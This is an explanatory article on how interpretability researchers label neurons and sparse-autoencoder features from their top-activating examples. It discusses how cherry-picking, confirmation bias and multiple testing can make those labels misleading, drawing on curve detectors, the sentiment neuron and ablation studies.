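# Cherry-picking and confirmation bias in claims about what neurons mean

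## How neurons are labelled from their top examples

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of small computing elements called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. When the activation is high, researchers say that the neuron responds to the input, or fires. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good. Nobody decides in advance what a given neuron should respond to, so researchers have to find out afterwards.

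In interpretability, the standard first step in finding out what a neuron means is to run a large collection of inputs through the network, look at the few that activate the neuron most, and describe what they have in common. Those few inputs are the neuron's exemplars, and the short description is its label. Researchers then use labels to search a network for a concept, explain a particular output or decide which neurons to alter, so a wrong label can mislead them in much of their later work.

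### From activations to a label

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) set out the procedure exactly in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They sort the inputs d in a dataset D by the neuron's activation φ(d) and keep the m inputs with the largest values. A language model reads a text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the neuron has a separate activation at each token, so they rank each text by its highest activation.

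The number m is usually small. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, read the top ten sentences for each neuron. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, printed examples drawn from the top 20 texts. One of Bolukbasi and colleagues' datasets held 164,246 sentences, so a list of ten covers about one sentence in 16,000. The label is therefore based only on the text that activates the neuron most strongly.

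An invented case shows how much room this leaves. Suppose that these five sentences head the list for some neuron in a language model:

- Passengers for the 6.40 ferry should wait at the north pier.
- Fog held our flight at the gate for three hours.
- The last train to Leeds never came, so we slept at the station.
- Buses will not stop on Mill Road until Monday.
- She missed the tram and rang to say she would be late.

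One reader labels the neuron "public transport". Another labels it "delays" and can match that label to all five exemplars just as easily, counting the ferry sentence because it contains the word "wait", even though it describes no delay. Rereading the exemplars will not show which label is right, but testing the neuron on two sentences outside the list would help: "The tram was clean and almost empty" and "The plumber came two hours late". If the neuron fires on neither, both labels are wrong as they stand, and it may fire only when a vehicle and a delay appear together.

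The same problem occurs with real neurons. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes an image neuron that responds to cartons but could be labelled "cat", because cats in photographs often sit in cartons. Similarly, a neuron that responds to spiderwebs could be labelled "spider". *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a language model unit whose existing label was "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to fit that label failed to activate the unit, which was actually triggered by the word "Hates" in film titles. The wrong label still described this word correctly, since "Hates" is a third-person singular verb.

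### Neurons with several meanings, and units that are not neurons

Many neurons do not have the single meaning assumed so far. They are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe one in *Zoom In*, an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether cats and cars shared some subtle visual property by generating images that maximise the neuron's activation. The images contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. A single label describes such a neuron poorly, and *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that requiring one description per neuron produces vague generalisations that miss the specific patterns.

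The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that a network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. They add that features whose directions do not overlap can also produce polysemantic neurons if those directions do not line up with the neurons.

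If the meaningful directions run across many neurons, it makes sense to look for those directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few active features from a very large set. Feature i has the activation fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where x is the list of the layer's activations. The SAE reconstructs x as x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total feature activation, and the penalty keeps most features at zero on any one input. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token.

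Like a neuron, an SAE feature has an activation on every input, so researchers label it in the same way, by finding its exemplars and inferring a label from them. A "unit" is any single component whose activation a researcher can measure, including neurons and SAE features.

Nobody can label 34 million units by hand, so language models now do much of the reading. This approach dates from 2023, when OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* described using GPT-4 to label each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2. GPT-4 then predicted from the label alone where the neuron would activate, and the label's automated score measured how closely those predictions matched the actual activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduced tests of the same kind that need less compute.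 In detection, a model is given only the label and picks out the texts that activate the unit. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones that activate the unit.

### The choices between network and claim

Researchers make at least seven decisions in going from a trained network to a published sentence such as "this neuron detects curves", and most readers of the sentence see few of them. These decisions can introduce several kinds of error, any of which a careful and honest researcher can make. Cherry-picking distorts what reaches the public by presenting the cases that support a claim and leaving out the others. A paper might show only the units with clean lists of top examples, or print only the examples that fit a unit's label. Two other errors distort what the researcher believes in the first place. Confirmation bias means seeking or reading evidence in ways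 that favour a hypothesis one already holds, and apophenia means seeing a meaningful pattern in material that does not contain one.

Labelling a neuron starts with choosing a dataset, and that choice can change the label. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google, across several collections of text. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages they described historical events with dates, and in novels they described characters pulling a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a coherent list and a confident label. The sentences in each list do share something, but crediting that pattern to the neuron is a mistake and a form of apophenia. A researcher who tries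 several datasets and reports only the one with the neatest list is also cherry-picking.

Labels based on top examples are even less reliable when the dataset is narrow. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) prints some of the image-patch captions and activations that an automated labeller receives for one SAE feature of a vision model. A patch of blue and white sky has an activation of 6, a green leaf 6, a grassy field 5, a bird's wing 3 and a bird's feathers 3. A labeller could easily write "nature" for these, but the images come from CUB, a collection of bird photographs, where almost any handful of patches would presumably fit that label.

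The dataset also determines which units have top examples. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through a language model and found that, in an average layer, 15 percent of the features in a large SAE never activated. With text closer to the model's training data, the figure fell to 1 percent.

Templeton and colleagues studied the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected it to contain "interesting, abstract features". Choosing a layer this way is a sensible use of limited resources, but it also selects units on a large scale. It becomes cherry-picking if researchers treat findings from a promising layer as representative of the whole model.

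Within the layer, researchers choose which units to inspect and which of those to show, and complaints of cherry-picking are usually about these choices. They can hand-pick units that seem clear or interesting, or draw them at random, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with their neurons. Templeton and colleagues opened with four hand-picked features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They said that they had chosen features with straightforward interpretations and that the four were not representative, and they analysed randomly sampled features separately. Such statements are needed because there are so many features to choose from. About 65 percent of the features in their largest SAE never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, which still leaves almost 12 million. If only one in 10,000 of those had a clean list of top examples, an author could choose among more than a thousand.

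A label also depends on how many examples are used and which part of the activation range they come from. Paulo and colleagues gave their labelling model 40 examples per feature and compared ways of choosing them. Labels based on the top of the range were concise and described the strongest examples well, but they failed on weaker activations. Examples from the whole range sometimes led to labels too broad to mean much. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) demonstrates a case in which the strongest examples gave no sign of a bias that the model was known to have, while examples from the middle of the range revealed it. Using only the top examples is a form of cherry-picking even when a fixed rule selects them, and printing four of the top 20 adds a further selection by hand.

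The way the top examples are displayed can also guide the reader. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes variants that black out the parts of an image where the unit is inactive, or overlay a heat map. Both direct the reader to the right region but leave open which property of that region matters.

Somebody then has to settle on one story, and here the way is open to apophenia and confirmation bias. Choi and colleagues give an unusually clear view of the alternatives. One neuron's exemplars included an American securities notice in capital letters, a Russian explanation of a modelling method, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. A language model proposed five labels, and an automated score, with 1 as a perfect result, measured how well each predicted the neuron's activations on texts outside the list:

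| Proposed label (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| delimited terms, mostly technical or context-specific | 0.04 |
| stability, reliability or doubts about quality | 0.08 |
| certain capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |

The label "official documentation" has almost no predictive value, although it is an understandable reading of a list that includes a securities notice and a bug report. A person who reads exemplars without a score for predictive value has only the feeling that the label fits, and once they have a label in mind, the remaining exemplars tend to look like further support for it.

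The last decision in labelling a neuron is when to stop checking. Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence for calling a family of InceptionV1 neurons curve detectors. Besides examining exemplars, they generated images to maximise the activation, tested the neurons on artificial curves, rotated the exemplars to see whether the neuron for the next orientation took over, traced how earlier neurons feed the detectors and how later ones use them, and set weights by hand to build their own curve detectors. They still allowed that something rare might also make the neurons fire. Few neurons are checked this thoroughly. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which studies how AI agents use software tools, makes short labels from top exemplars and calls them "brief interpretability anchors", a modest description that probably suits the amount of work behind them.

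Stopping early and choosing checks that the label can hardly fail both favour what the researcher already believes. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate, from 0 to 3, how well a feature's description matched the texts that activated it. A good result shows that the concept is present when the feature is active, but not that the feature is active whenever the concept is present. Testing that requires starting from examples of the concept and looking for ones where the feature is inactive. Bouanani and colleagues do something close to this. For each exemplar, they find the most similar image on which the neuron's activation is below its average. If a neuron's top images all show cats in cartons, a low-activation image of a cat without a carton would show that the label "cat" is wrong.

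### Three positions

Researchers disagree about how far to trust a published label, given all these decisions. Some hold that hand-picked units are sound evidence for limited claims, such as that a network contains at least some units with a clear meaning. Critics reply that hand-picking misrepresents the network, because readers will assume that a few clean units are typical. A more radical objection is that a coherent list of top examples is weak evidence even for a unit chosen at random, because such lists can also support a confident label for a random direction, as Shi and colleagues note. A random direction is a randomly weighted combination of neurons.

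## The case for publishing hand-picked neurons

The case for publishing hand-picked neurons comes mostly from a group of researchers around Chris Olah who studied image classifiers. They made it in two essays, *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) and the later *Zoom In*, and in several long studies of particular neurons. At the time, researchers disagreed about whether single neurons meant anything. According to Olah and colleagues, many people took meaningful neurons almost for granted, while others thought the published cases were mistakes. Some sceptics believed that image classifiers respond mainly to texture, or to patterns that people cannot perceive.

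*Zoom In* made three claims. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and that researchers can study them rigorously. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, often just a single neuron. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and compared them to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which proved badly wrong. They had only anecdotal evidence for their own third claim, such as curve detectors in four different image classifiers.

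### What one neuron can prove

If the dispute is over whether any neuron in a network tracks a property that people can describe, one example is enough to settle it. It doesn't matter how someone found that neuron or how many hard-to-interpret ones they passed over.

Selection can still cause errors earlier, when a researcher decides that the neuron really is an example. Among thousands of neurons, a few will have tidy exemplars by luck, and a researcher who picks the neurons with the tidiest exemplars will pick those too. The exemplars that got a neuron chosen are therefore weak evidence that it means what it seems to mean. An existence proof also needs evidence from tests that the neuron could have failed.

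### Ten curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tried to supply that evidence for ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1, hoping to persuade sceptics that at least curve detectors exist. They picked curves because they are a modest step beyond edges, which almost everyone agrees networks detect, and because artificial curves are easy to draw. The neurons are also close enough to the input for a researcher to trace every connection back to it.

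It is fairly easy to show that an image contains a curve whenever one of these neurons fires strongly. Cammarata and colleagues wanted to defend four harder claims: that the curve itself causes the firing, that the neurons respond to curves of many sizes and colours, that they have no important second function, and that together they cover every orientation. Of the seven lines of evidence in *Zoom In*, five do not start from the neuron's exemplars:

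| Line of evidence | What the researchers did | Starts from exemplars? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Adjusted an image by small steps to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible, and got curves | No |
| Dataset examples | Looked at real images that activate the neuron strongly or moderately | Yes |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves with chosen orientations, curvatures and backgrounds | No |
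| Joint tuning | Rotated images that activate one detector until the next detector took over | Yes |
| Implementation | Read a method for detecting curves from the weights that feed the neuron | No |
| Use | Checked that later neurons which use the detectors respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes | No |
| Handwritten circuit | Set weights by hand to build curve detectors and compared them with the real ones | No |

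The evidence from implementation and use depends on knowing what the neighbouring neurons respond to, so a wrong label on a neighbour could mislead here as well. The handwritten circuit in *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) is harder to dismiss. Its handmade neurons responded much like the real ones to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations, which probably would not have happened if the account of how the real ones work were badly mistaken.

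Even here, exemplars alone could have led to a wrong label. Cammarata and colleagues studied neuron 3b:379 most closely, and many of the images that activated it most strongly showed clocks. To find out what in those images mattered, they multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the weights leading to the neuron and generated pictures of whatever had contributed most. The pictures showed curves. Drawn curves without clocks activated the detectors by up to 24 standard deviations above the average for real images. Drawn angles activated them less, and the response grew as the corner became rounder.

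In a blinded test, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing how strongly each one activated neuron 3b:379. The images were a random sample from across the neuron's full activation range, including weak and negative activations. The labels separated well by activation, and the strongest activations came from images he had labeled as curves.

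At lower activations, many of the images were in neither curve group. The team generated pictures of what had driven those activations, found subtle curves in many of them, and concluded that the neuron was detecting curves the labeller had missed. They may well be right, since Cammarata reported afterimages from staring at so many curves. But they describe no blinding for this second look, and a hypothesis becomes hard to refute if its misses are counted as the labeller's errors. They also weighted each activation by how often it occurs to estimate how much of the neuron's total output comes from each kind of image. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent, and the team attributed the rest to labelling errors and misfires on noisy images.

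The study makes a very good case that curves cause these neurons to fire, but a weaker case that the neurons do nothing else.

### Starting where understanding is possible

A second argument is that a young field should start with qualitative discoveries. Olah and colleagues compared interpretability to early microscopy. By their account, microscopes languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result, and they saw no shame in interpretability producing such results too. They wanted researchers to study a network as a biologist studies an organism, and to make falsifiable claims about small parts of it.

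The comparison is fair up to a point, but Hooke's drawings could not have shown that nearly all living things consist of cells. People learned that by looking at many other living things.

Studying neurons closely also takes a long time. Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the curve family in a week and spent months on it. At that pace nobody can study a large random sample of neurons, and if a team has time for only ten, it makes sense to choose ten on which the tests are likely to work. Yet they also wrote that they had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance and, much more broadly, that a quick look is usually enough to find a neuron family's main function. For the curve family, the first glance and the months of work agreed, but the family was unusually easy and was chosen partly for that reason. The agreement is therefore little evidence of how often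 a quick look is right about other families.

### Labels as hypotheses

Defenders can accept that first labels are often wrong, provided that somebody later tests them. In *Feature Visualization*, one generated image for a neuron in InceptionV1 suggested that it responded to the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images at once, using an objective that favoured differences between them. Some of the images had no eyes and one curved the wrong way for a head, so the researchers changed the label to fur texture. The neuron's exemplars broadly fitted the new label, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

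Researchers sometimes find neurons that none of them expected, such as those in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), which respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. Olah and colleagues were confused by these neurons at first, and later decided that they help to find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. Confirmation bias is less of a worry when nobody had the label in mind beforehand, though researchers can still see a pattern that isn't there.

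Calling a neuron's label a hypothesis is a defence for publishing it only if the label leads to predictions that someone tests. Olah and colleagues proposed that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

### Selecting in the open

The remaining argument is that readers cannot complain of being misled when authors tell them how they chose their examples. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert captioned one set of images "hand-picked for interpretability", and their appendix showed generated images for every channel of the network (a channel is one feature detector applied across the whole image). They also showed the cat-and-car neuron that *Zoom In* later described, and took it as a sign that neurons may not be the right units for understanding networks.

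The hand-picked images were of random directions, and the authors stated beside them that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single neurons do. The images show that a random direction can look meaningful, but the authors' only evidence for how often this happens was their own experience. Disclosure therefore answers the charge of dishonesty but doesn't give the reader a measured frequency.

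### Sparse circuits in language models

Most of this work concerned image classifiers from before 2021. Interest then moved towards SAEs because polysemantic neurons had blocked much of the original project, according to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024). In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues offered new support for single neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

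They asked how few neurons a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, needs for a simple piece of grammar. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let m be the size of that preference. For each neuron they took the change in its activation when the subject switches between singular and plural, and multiplied it by an estimate of how strongly the neuron affects m. They kept the neurons with the highest scores as the circuit C and fixed every other neuron at its average activation. Faithfulness is then the share of the model's preference that survives:

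faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every neuron fixed at its average. About 200 neurons gave a faithfulness close to 1 on sentences that weren't used to select them. Circuits of SAE features were no sparser.

A formula, not a person, chose the neurons in this result for their effect on the output. Because clarity was not a criterion, the result does not show that the neurons have clear meanings. It does remove one objection to studying single neurons, which is that any behaviour is spread over too many of them to follow.

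In the paper's best-known illustration, however, the same kind of scoring returned 257 neurons for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", and Arora and colleagues then picked out by hand 23 (about 9 percent) with "particularly meaningful descriptions". These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups in an earlier study of a different model. The match is less striking than they found it, because they knew the earlier groups and chose the neurons for their descriptions. They had also removed by hand 12 neurons that were active on every task.

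The researchers tested the groups by multiplying each group's activations by a chosen factor and observing the model's answer. Scaling five of the six groups changed the top answer in ways that fitted their labels, but scaling the "state" group did not change it. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. These results are good evidence about what these neurons do, but they don't show what the other 234 do or whether an account of 23 neurons describes the circuit.

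They handle selection better in their study of addition. They searched for neurons whose effect on the answer depends on the last digit of the sum, and found at least one for every digit. For sums ending in 1, the best neuron had an AUROC of 0.999, meaning its score was higher for a sum ending in 1 than for a sum ending in another digit in 99.9 percent of random pairs. A search like this always returns a best neuron, so they repeated it for remainders that should not matter in decimal arithmetic, such as the remainder after dividing by 3, and found almost nothing. The automatic label for the 0.999 neuron, written from its exemplars, was about the word "and" before lists.

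Two later papers qualify the result. In *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the same team drew 128 neurons at random from each layer and traced what made them fire on their exemplars. Beyond the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens did not explain the firing well, so a reader who looks only at the words around the highlighted token can miss the cause. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studied transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to imitate a layer's computation. In late layers, over half of all feature activations came from features that closely copy a single neuron, which is encouraging for anyone who studies neurons. At the top of their activation range, the neurons were about as easy to tell apart as transcoder features, but they did noticeably worse across the whole range. This means a neuron shown only by its exemplars will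 tend to look cleaner than it is.

### From "some neurons" to "neurons"

The main objection is that readers who are shown some neurons with clear meanings assume that neurons in general have clear meanings, whatever the captions state. The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper has pressed this objection against this line of work.

Defenders can reply that Olah and colleagues warned readers that their essay might be giving "an overly rosy picture" and went on to describe polysemantic neurons as a major challenge. Authors aren't responsible for every careless reading, and if they withheld good examples, sceptics would have nothing to examine.

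The reply would be stronger if *Zoom In* had claimed only that some neurons are understandable. In the same essay, Olah and colleagues wrote that thousands of hours of study had led them to believe that "the typical case" is an understandable neuron, or in some cases an understandable direction. That is a claim about the base rate, and they gave no count to support it. Their experience is some evidence, but readers cannot check it, and the researchers were looking for meaning and could spend more time wherever they found it.

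Hand-picked neurons can support the claim that a network contains at least one unit of a certain kind, if the unit has passed tests beyond its exemplars. They can also show one way a network carries out a computation, and that a method of study works at least once. They cannot support a claim about most neurons, or about how reliable quick labels are. They are also useless for comparing methods or models, because a researcher can keep searching until they have ten clean neurons and ten clean SAE features, even if one kind is much rarer. Such comparisons need random draws and raters who do not know which model a neuron came from, as in the blinded ratings that Anthropic researchers published in 2022.

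## The case that hand-picked neurons misrepresent the network

Critics of hand-picking mostly accept that a few neurons, such as the curve detectors, have passed hard tests, but they object to what readers assume about the rest. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that pictures of single neurons encourage three unchecked assumptions: that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron has a clearly bounded role in the network, and that the neuron is typical of the network.

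Hand-picking does the most damage to claims about a whole layer, because readers can learn almost nothing about a layer's other neurons from a gallery of its ten clearest. It also affects claims about a single neuron, because researchers choose which examples to show as well as which neurons. Leavitt and Morcos warned that looking through pictures leads to cherry-picking "intentionally or unintentionally", and compared the pictures to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already believe in an inkblot. Each choice researchers make after seeing the data adds to what statisticians call researcher degrees of freedom.

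Leavitt and Morcos used an example from Ferenc Huszár to show how different a picture can be from what a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron responds to images of static, in which every pixel is an independent draw from a bell curve. The most probable image is plain grey, because the middle value is the most likely for each pixel. But static almost never looks plain grey. With d pixels and a standard deviation of σ, nearly every sample is about σ√d away from the grey image. A method that generates the "optimal" input for this neuron may therefore produce a grey square unlike any of the images that make it fire. Leavitt and Morcos advised researchers to be more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it feels, and to show where each example falls in the full range.

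### How luck can fill a gallery

Suppose a layer has 3,072 neurons, each with a label that is right on 60 percent of inputs. A researcher checks every label against ten examples and keeps the neurons whose labels fit all ten. If the examples are independent, each neuron passes with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent, so about 19 neurons pass. The researcher could fill a gallery with these neurons, although their labels are no more accurate than the others.

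On ten new examples, each of the 19 labels will fit about six on average, and the chance that even one of them gets a second perfect score is about 11 percent. The first scores depended partly on the labels' accuracy and partly on luck with the first ten examples. The researcher selected for both, but only the accuracy carries over to new examples.

The number of lucky passes depends heavily on how generously the researcher reads:

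| Share of examples the label seems to fit | Neurons expected to pass, of 3,072 |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3 |
| 60 percent | 19 |
| 70 percent | 87 |
| 80 percent | 330 |

Confirmation bias therefore makes cherry-picking easier. A reader who stretches the label "delays" to fit an ordinary ferry notice moves down this table. Similar examples have the same effect, because if the ten examples are really five pairs of near-duplicates, a label that is right 60 percent of the time has only five chances to fail, and about 239 neurons pass.

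A real layer presumably has some good labels too. If 5 percent of the neurons have labels that are right 95 percent of the time and the rest have labels that are right 60 percent of the time, about 92 good labels and 18 weak ones pass. If only 0.5 percent of the neurons have good labels, about 9 good labels and 18 weak ones pass. A reader who sees only the gallery cannot tell these two layers apart, because it doesn't show what share of all the labels in the layer are good.

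The usual correction is to require stronger evidence when testing more hypotheses. To keep the chance that any neuron in the layer passes by luck below 5 percent, each neuron's chance must be below 0.05/3,072, or about 1 in 61,000. That requires 22 examples per neuron instead of ten.

### Casper's comparison

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 300 works on the insides of neural networks in *Toward Transparent AI* and called cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, later criticized particular papers for it in a series of essays. He compared the cover images of *Feature Visualization* with images generated for neurons in a deep layer of Inception-v4, a later network of the same family. The cover images are easy to describe, but the Inception-v4 images are much less clear, and Casper, who often works with such images, considered them typical.

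This comparison is a weak measurement because the images come from different networks, and nobody rated them blind or counted the clear ones. The full set of images in the appendix to *Feature Visualization* would allow a fairer comparison. But Casper is surely right that nobody should treat the images on a paper's cover as a representative sample.

Casper admits that he puts the most favorable examples first in his own papers, and he accepts that they help readers form a quick intuition. He objects to papers that rely on a series of hand-picked examples, without rigorous evaluation or any correction for the number of hypotheses tried, and he applies this criticism to the circuits in *Zoom In*. A layer of 3,072 neurons contains about 4.8 billion sets of three, so there are many groups to choose from. Casper adds that researchers can get a network to perform a task just by deleting the weights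 that don't help, so finding a subnetwork that does something is not impressive in itself.

Casper has the same suspicion about the choice of tasks. If researchers don't explain why they studied a particular behaviour, readers cannot know how many others they tried and dropped. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert saw car bonnets in the images for their cat-and-car neuron, but Casper thought they looked more like pool tables. He still calls polysemanticity a great hypothesis for this neuron, but says the evidence doesn't show that this account is complete.

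Casper calls the work he criticises valuable and foundational to his own thinking, and he wants exploratory research to continue. He finds that all the papers he discusses make a fairly compelling case for their hypotheses, and he says the curve-detector work leaves little room for plausible doubt. The arithmetic supports this, since luck among a few thousand neurons can produce ten matches out of ten but not responses 24 standard deviations above average. Multiple testing, though a serious problem for quick labels, is therefore a minor one for the curve detectors. Casper's remaining concern about them is that detecting curves is such a simple task.

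### Judging methods by their best cases

Cherry-picking can also mislead researchers about which methods to develop. Räuker and colleagues worry that it makes methods look more valuable than they are, and that it favours methods that can explain only simple parts of a network. Their example compares matching a feature to one neuron with matching it to a weighted combination of neurons. The second approach is strictly more general, but its advantage will not show if the chosen examples are all features that a single neuron represents.

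A method that explains 5 percent of neurons perfectly and produces nonsense for the rest would yield a better gallery of ten hand-picked neurons than a method that gives a decent account of 80 percent. But an engineer investigating a neuron that fired just before a model made a serious mistake should prefer the second method. Casper argues that if researchers keep rewarding the best galleries, they will get methods that do well in the best case, whereas safety work needs methods that do well on average or in the worst case.

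He and his colleagues ran a test with a fixed set of cases, so they could not leave out the ones on which a method failed. They planted 12 hidden triggers in an image classifier and asked people to identify them from multiple-choice options, using images produced by nine methods. Even the better methods had average success rates below 50 percent, and three of the four versions of feature visualization did poorly. This doesn't refute the published labels, because finding a planted trigger is a different task from labelling a neuron.

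Räuker and colleagues accept single successes as illustrations of a new method, but they ask researchers to add examples drawn at random or chosen to be difficult, and to say so if the method works only in limited cases.

### The sentiment neuron

An accurately labeled neuron can still misrepresent its network. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews. The model learned only to predict the next byte of text, which is usually one character. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to label reviews as positive or negative from the units' final activations. One unit had an unusually large weight in the classifier.

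A threshold on that single unit classified film reviews from IMDB with 92.30 percent accuracy, compared with 92.88 percent for all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that the unit held almost all the model's information about sentiment. They also fixed the unit's value while the model wrote new reviews. A value of 1 produced positive reviews and −1 produced negative ones, though some of the negative reviews included positive sentences.

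Luck is not a plausible explanation for that accuracy, even though the unit was the best of 4,096. Selection still affected the presentation. To show that the unit tracks the mood of a text, the researchers displayed six reviews drawn at random from 100 "high contrast" ones, so the six can represent only that set.

Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the claim about where the information was. They trained classifiers with and without the neuron on four sets of reviews and measured accuracy in percent:

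| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points, and on the Stanford data accuracy rose slightly. The neuron alone came within a point of the full set on IMDB, the dataset behind the original claim, but trailed by at least three points on the other three datasets.

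Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford data, each using 100 randomly chosen neurons. Most of them beat the sentiment neuron, which shows that plenty of information about sentiment lies elsewhere in the network and contradicts the original inference. The neuron may still track sentiment well, because a hundred weak predictors together can easily beat one strong predictor.

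Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each deletion, so their removal test showed whether other units held the same information, not whether the language model itself relied on the neuron. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos describe the result as a minimal effect on the network's own ability to detect sentiment, which is more than the test showed. The experiment with generated reviews is better evidence about the model itself, and in that experiment the neuron had a strong effect. Together, the results support the label "sentiment" but contradict the claim that the neuron held nearly all of the network's information about sentiment.

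### Whether selective neurons matter more

Readers of a gallery may also assume that clear neurons are especially important to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a version of this idea in image classifiers. They took each neuron's average activation for each class of image, such as "dog" or "truck", and calculated

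selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the average for the neuron's favourite class and μ_rest is its average across all the others. A score of 0 means that the neuron responds equally to every class, and 1 means that it responds to only one. They then set neurons to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's performance suffered.

Morcos and colleagues found that a neuron's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much removing it harmed the network. The rank correlation between selectivity and harm was 0.095 in a small network that classified handwritten digits. In a network that classified small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less harm. Early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective neurons might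 be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, they removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing more selective units tended to cause a larger drop in the worst-affected class. Chance will always somewhat inflate the largest drop among 365 classes, but it would not explain why the affected classes fit the units so well. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs.

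*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports a similar pattern for small groups. Removing 4 of a layer's 512 units cut accuracy at recognising ski resorts from 81.4 to 64.0 percent (guessing would give 50 percent). Removing the 20 units that mattered most for ski resorts cut that accuracy to 53.5 percent, but accuracy over all classes barely changed.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested whether networks need selective neurons by adding a term to the training objective that penalised or rewarded selectivity. Penalising it raised one network's accuracy by more than 2 percent. In another network, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 percent. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried.

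Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, offered an explanation for why networks have such neurons anyway. In the early and middle layers of their image classifier, selectivity rose sharply in the first few passes through the training data and then fell. Suppressing selectivity from the start harmed learning, but suppressing it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. They concluded that the selective neurons left in those layers are remnants of an early stage of training. Throughout training, however, removing selective neurons from the last group of layers did more damage than removing random ones.

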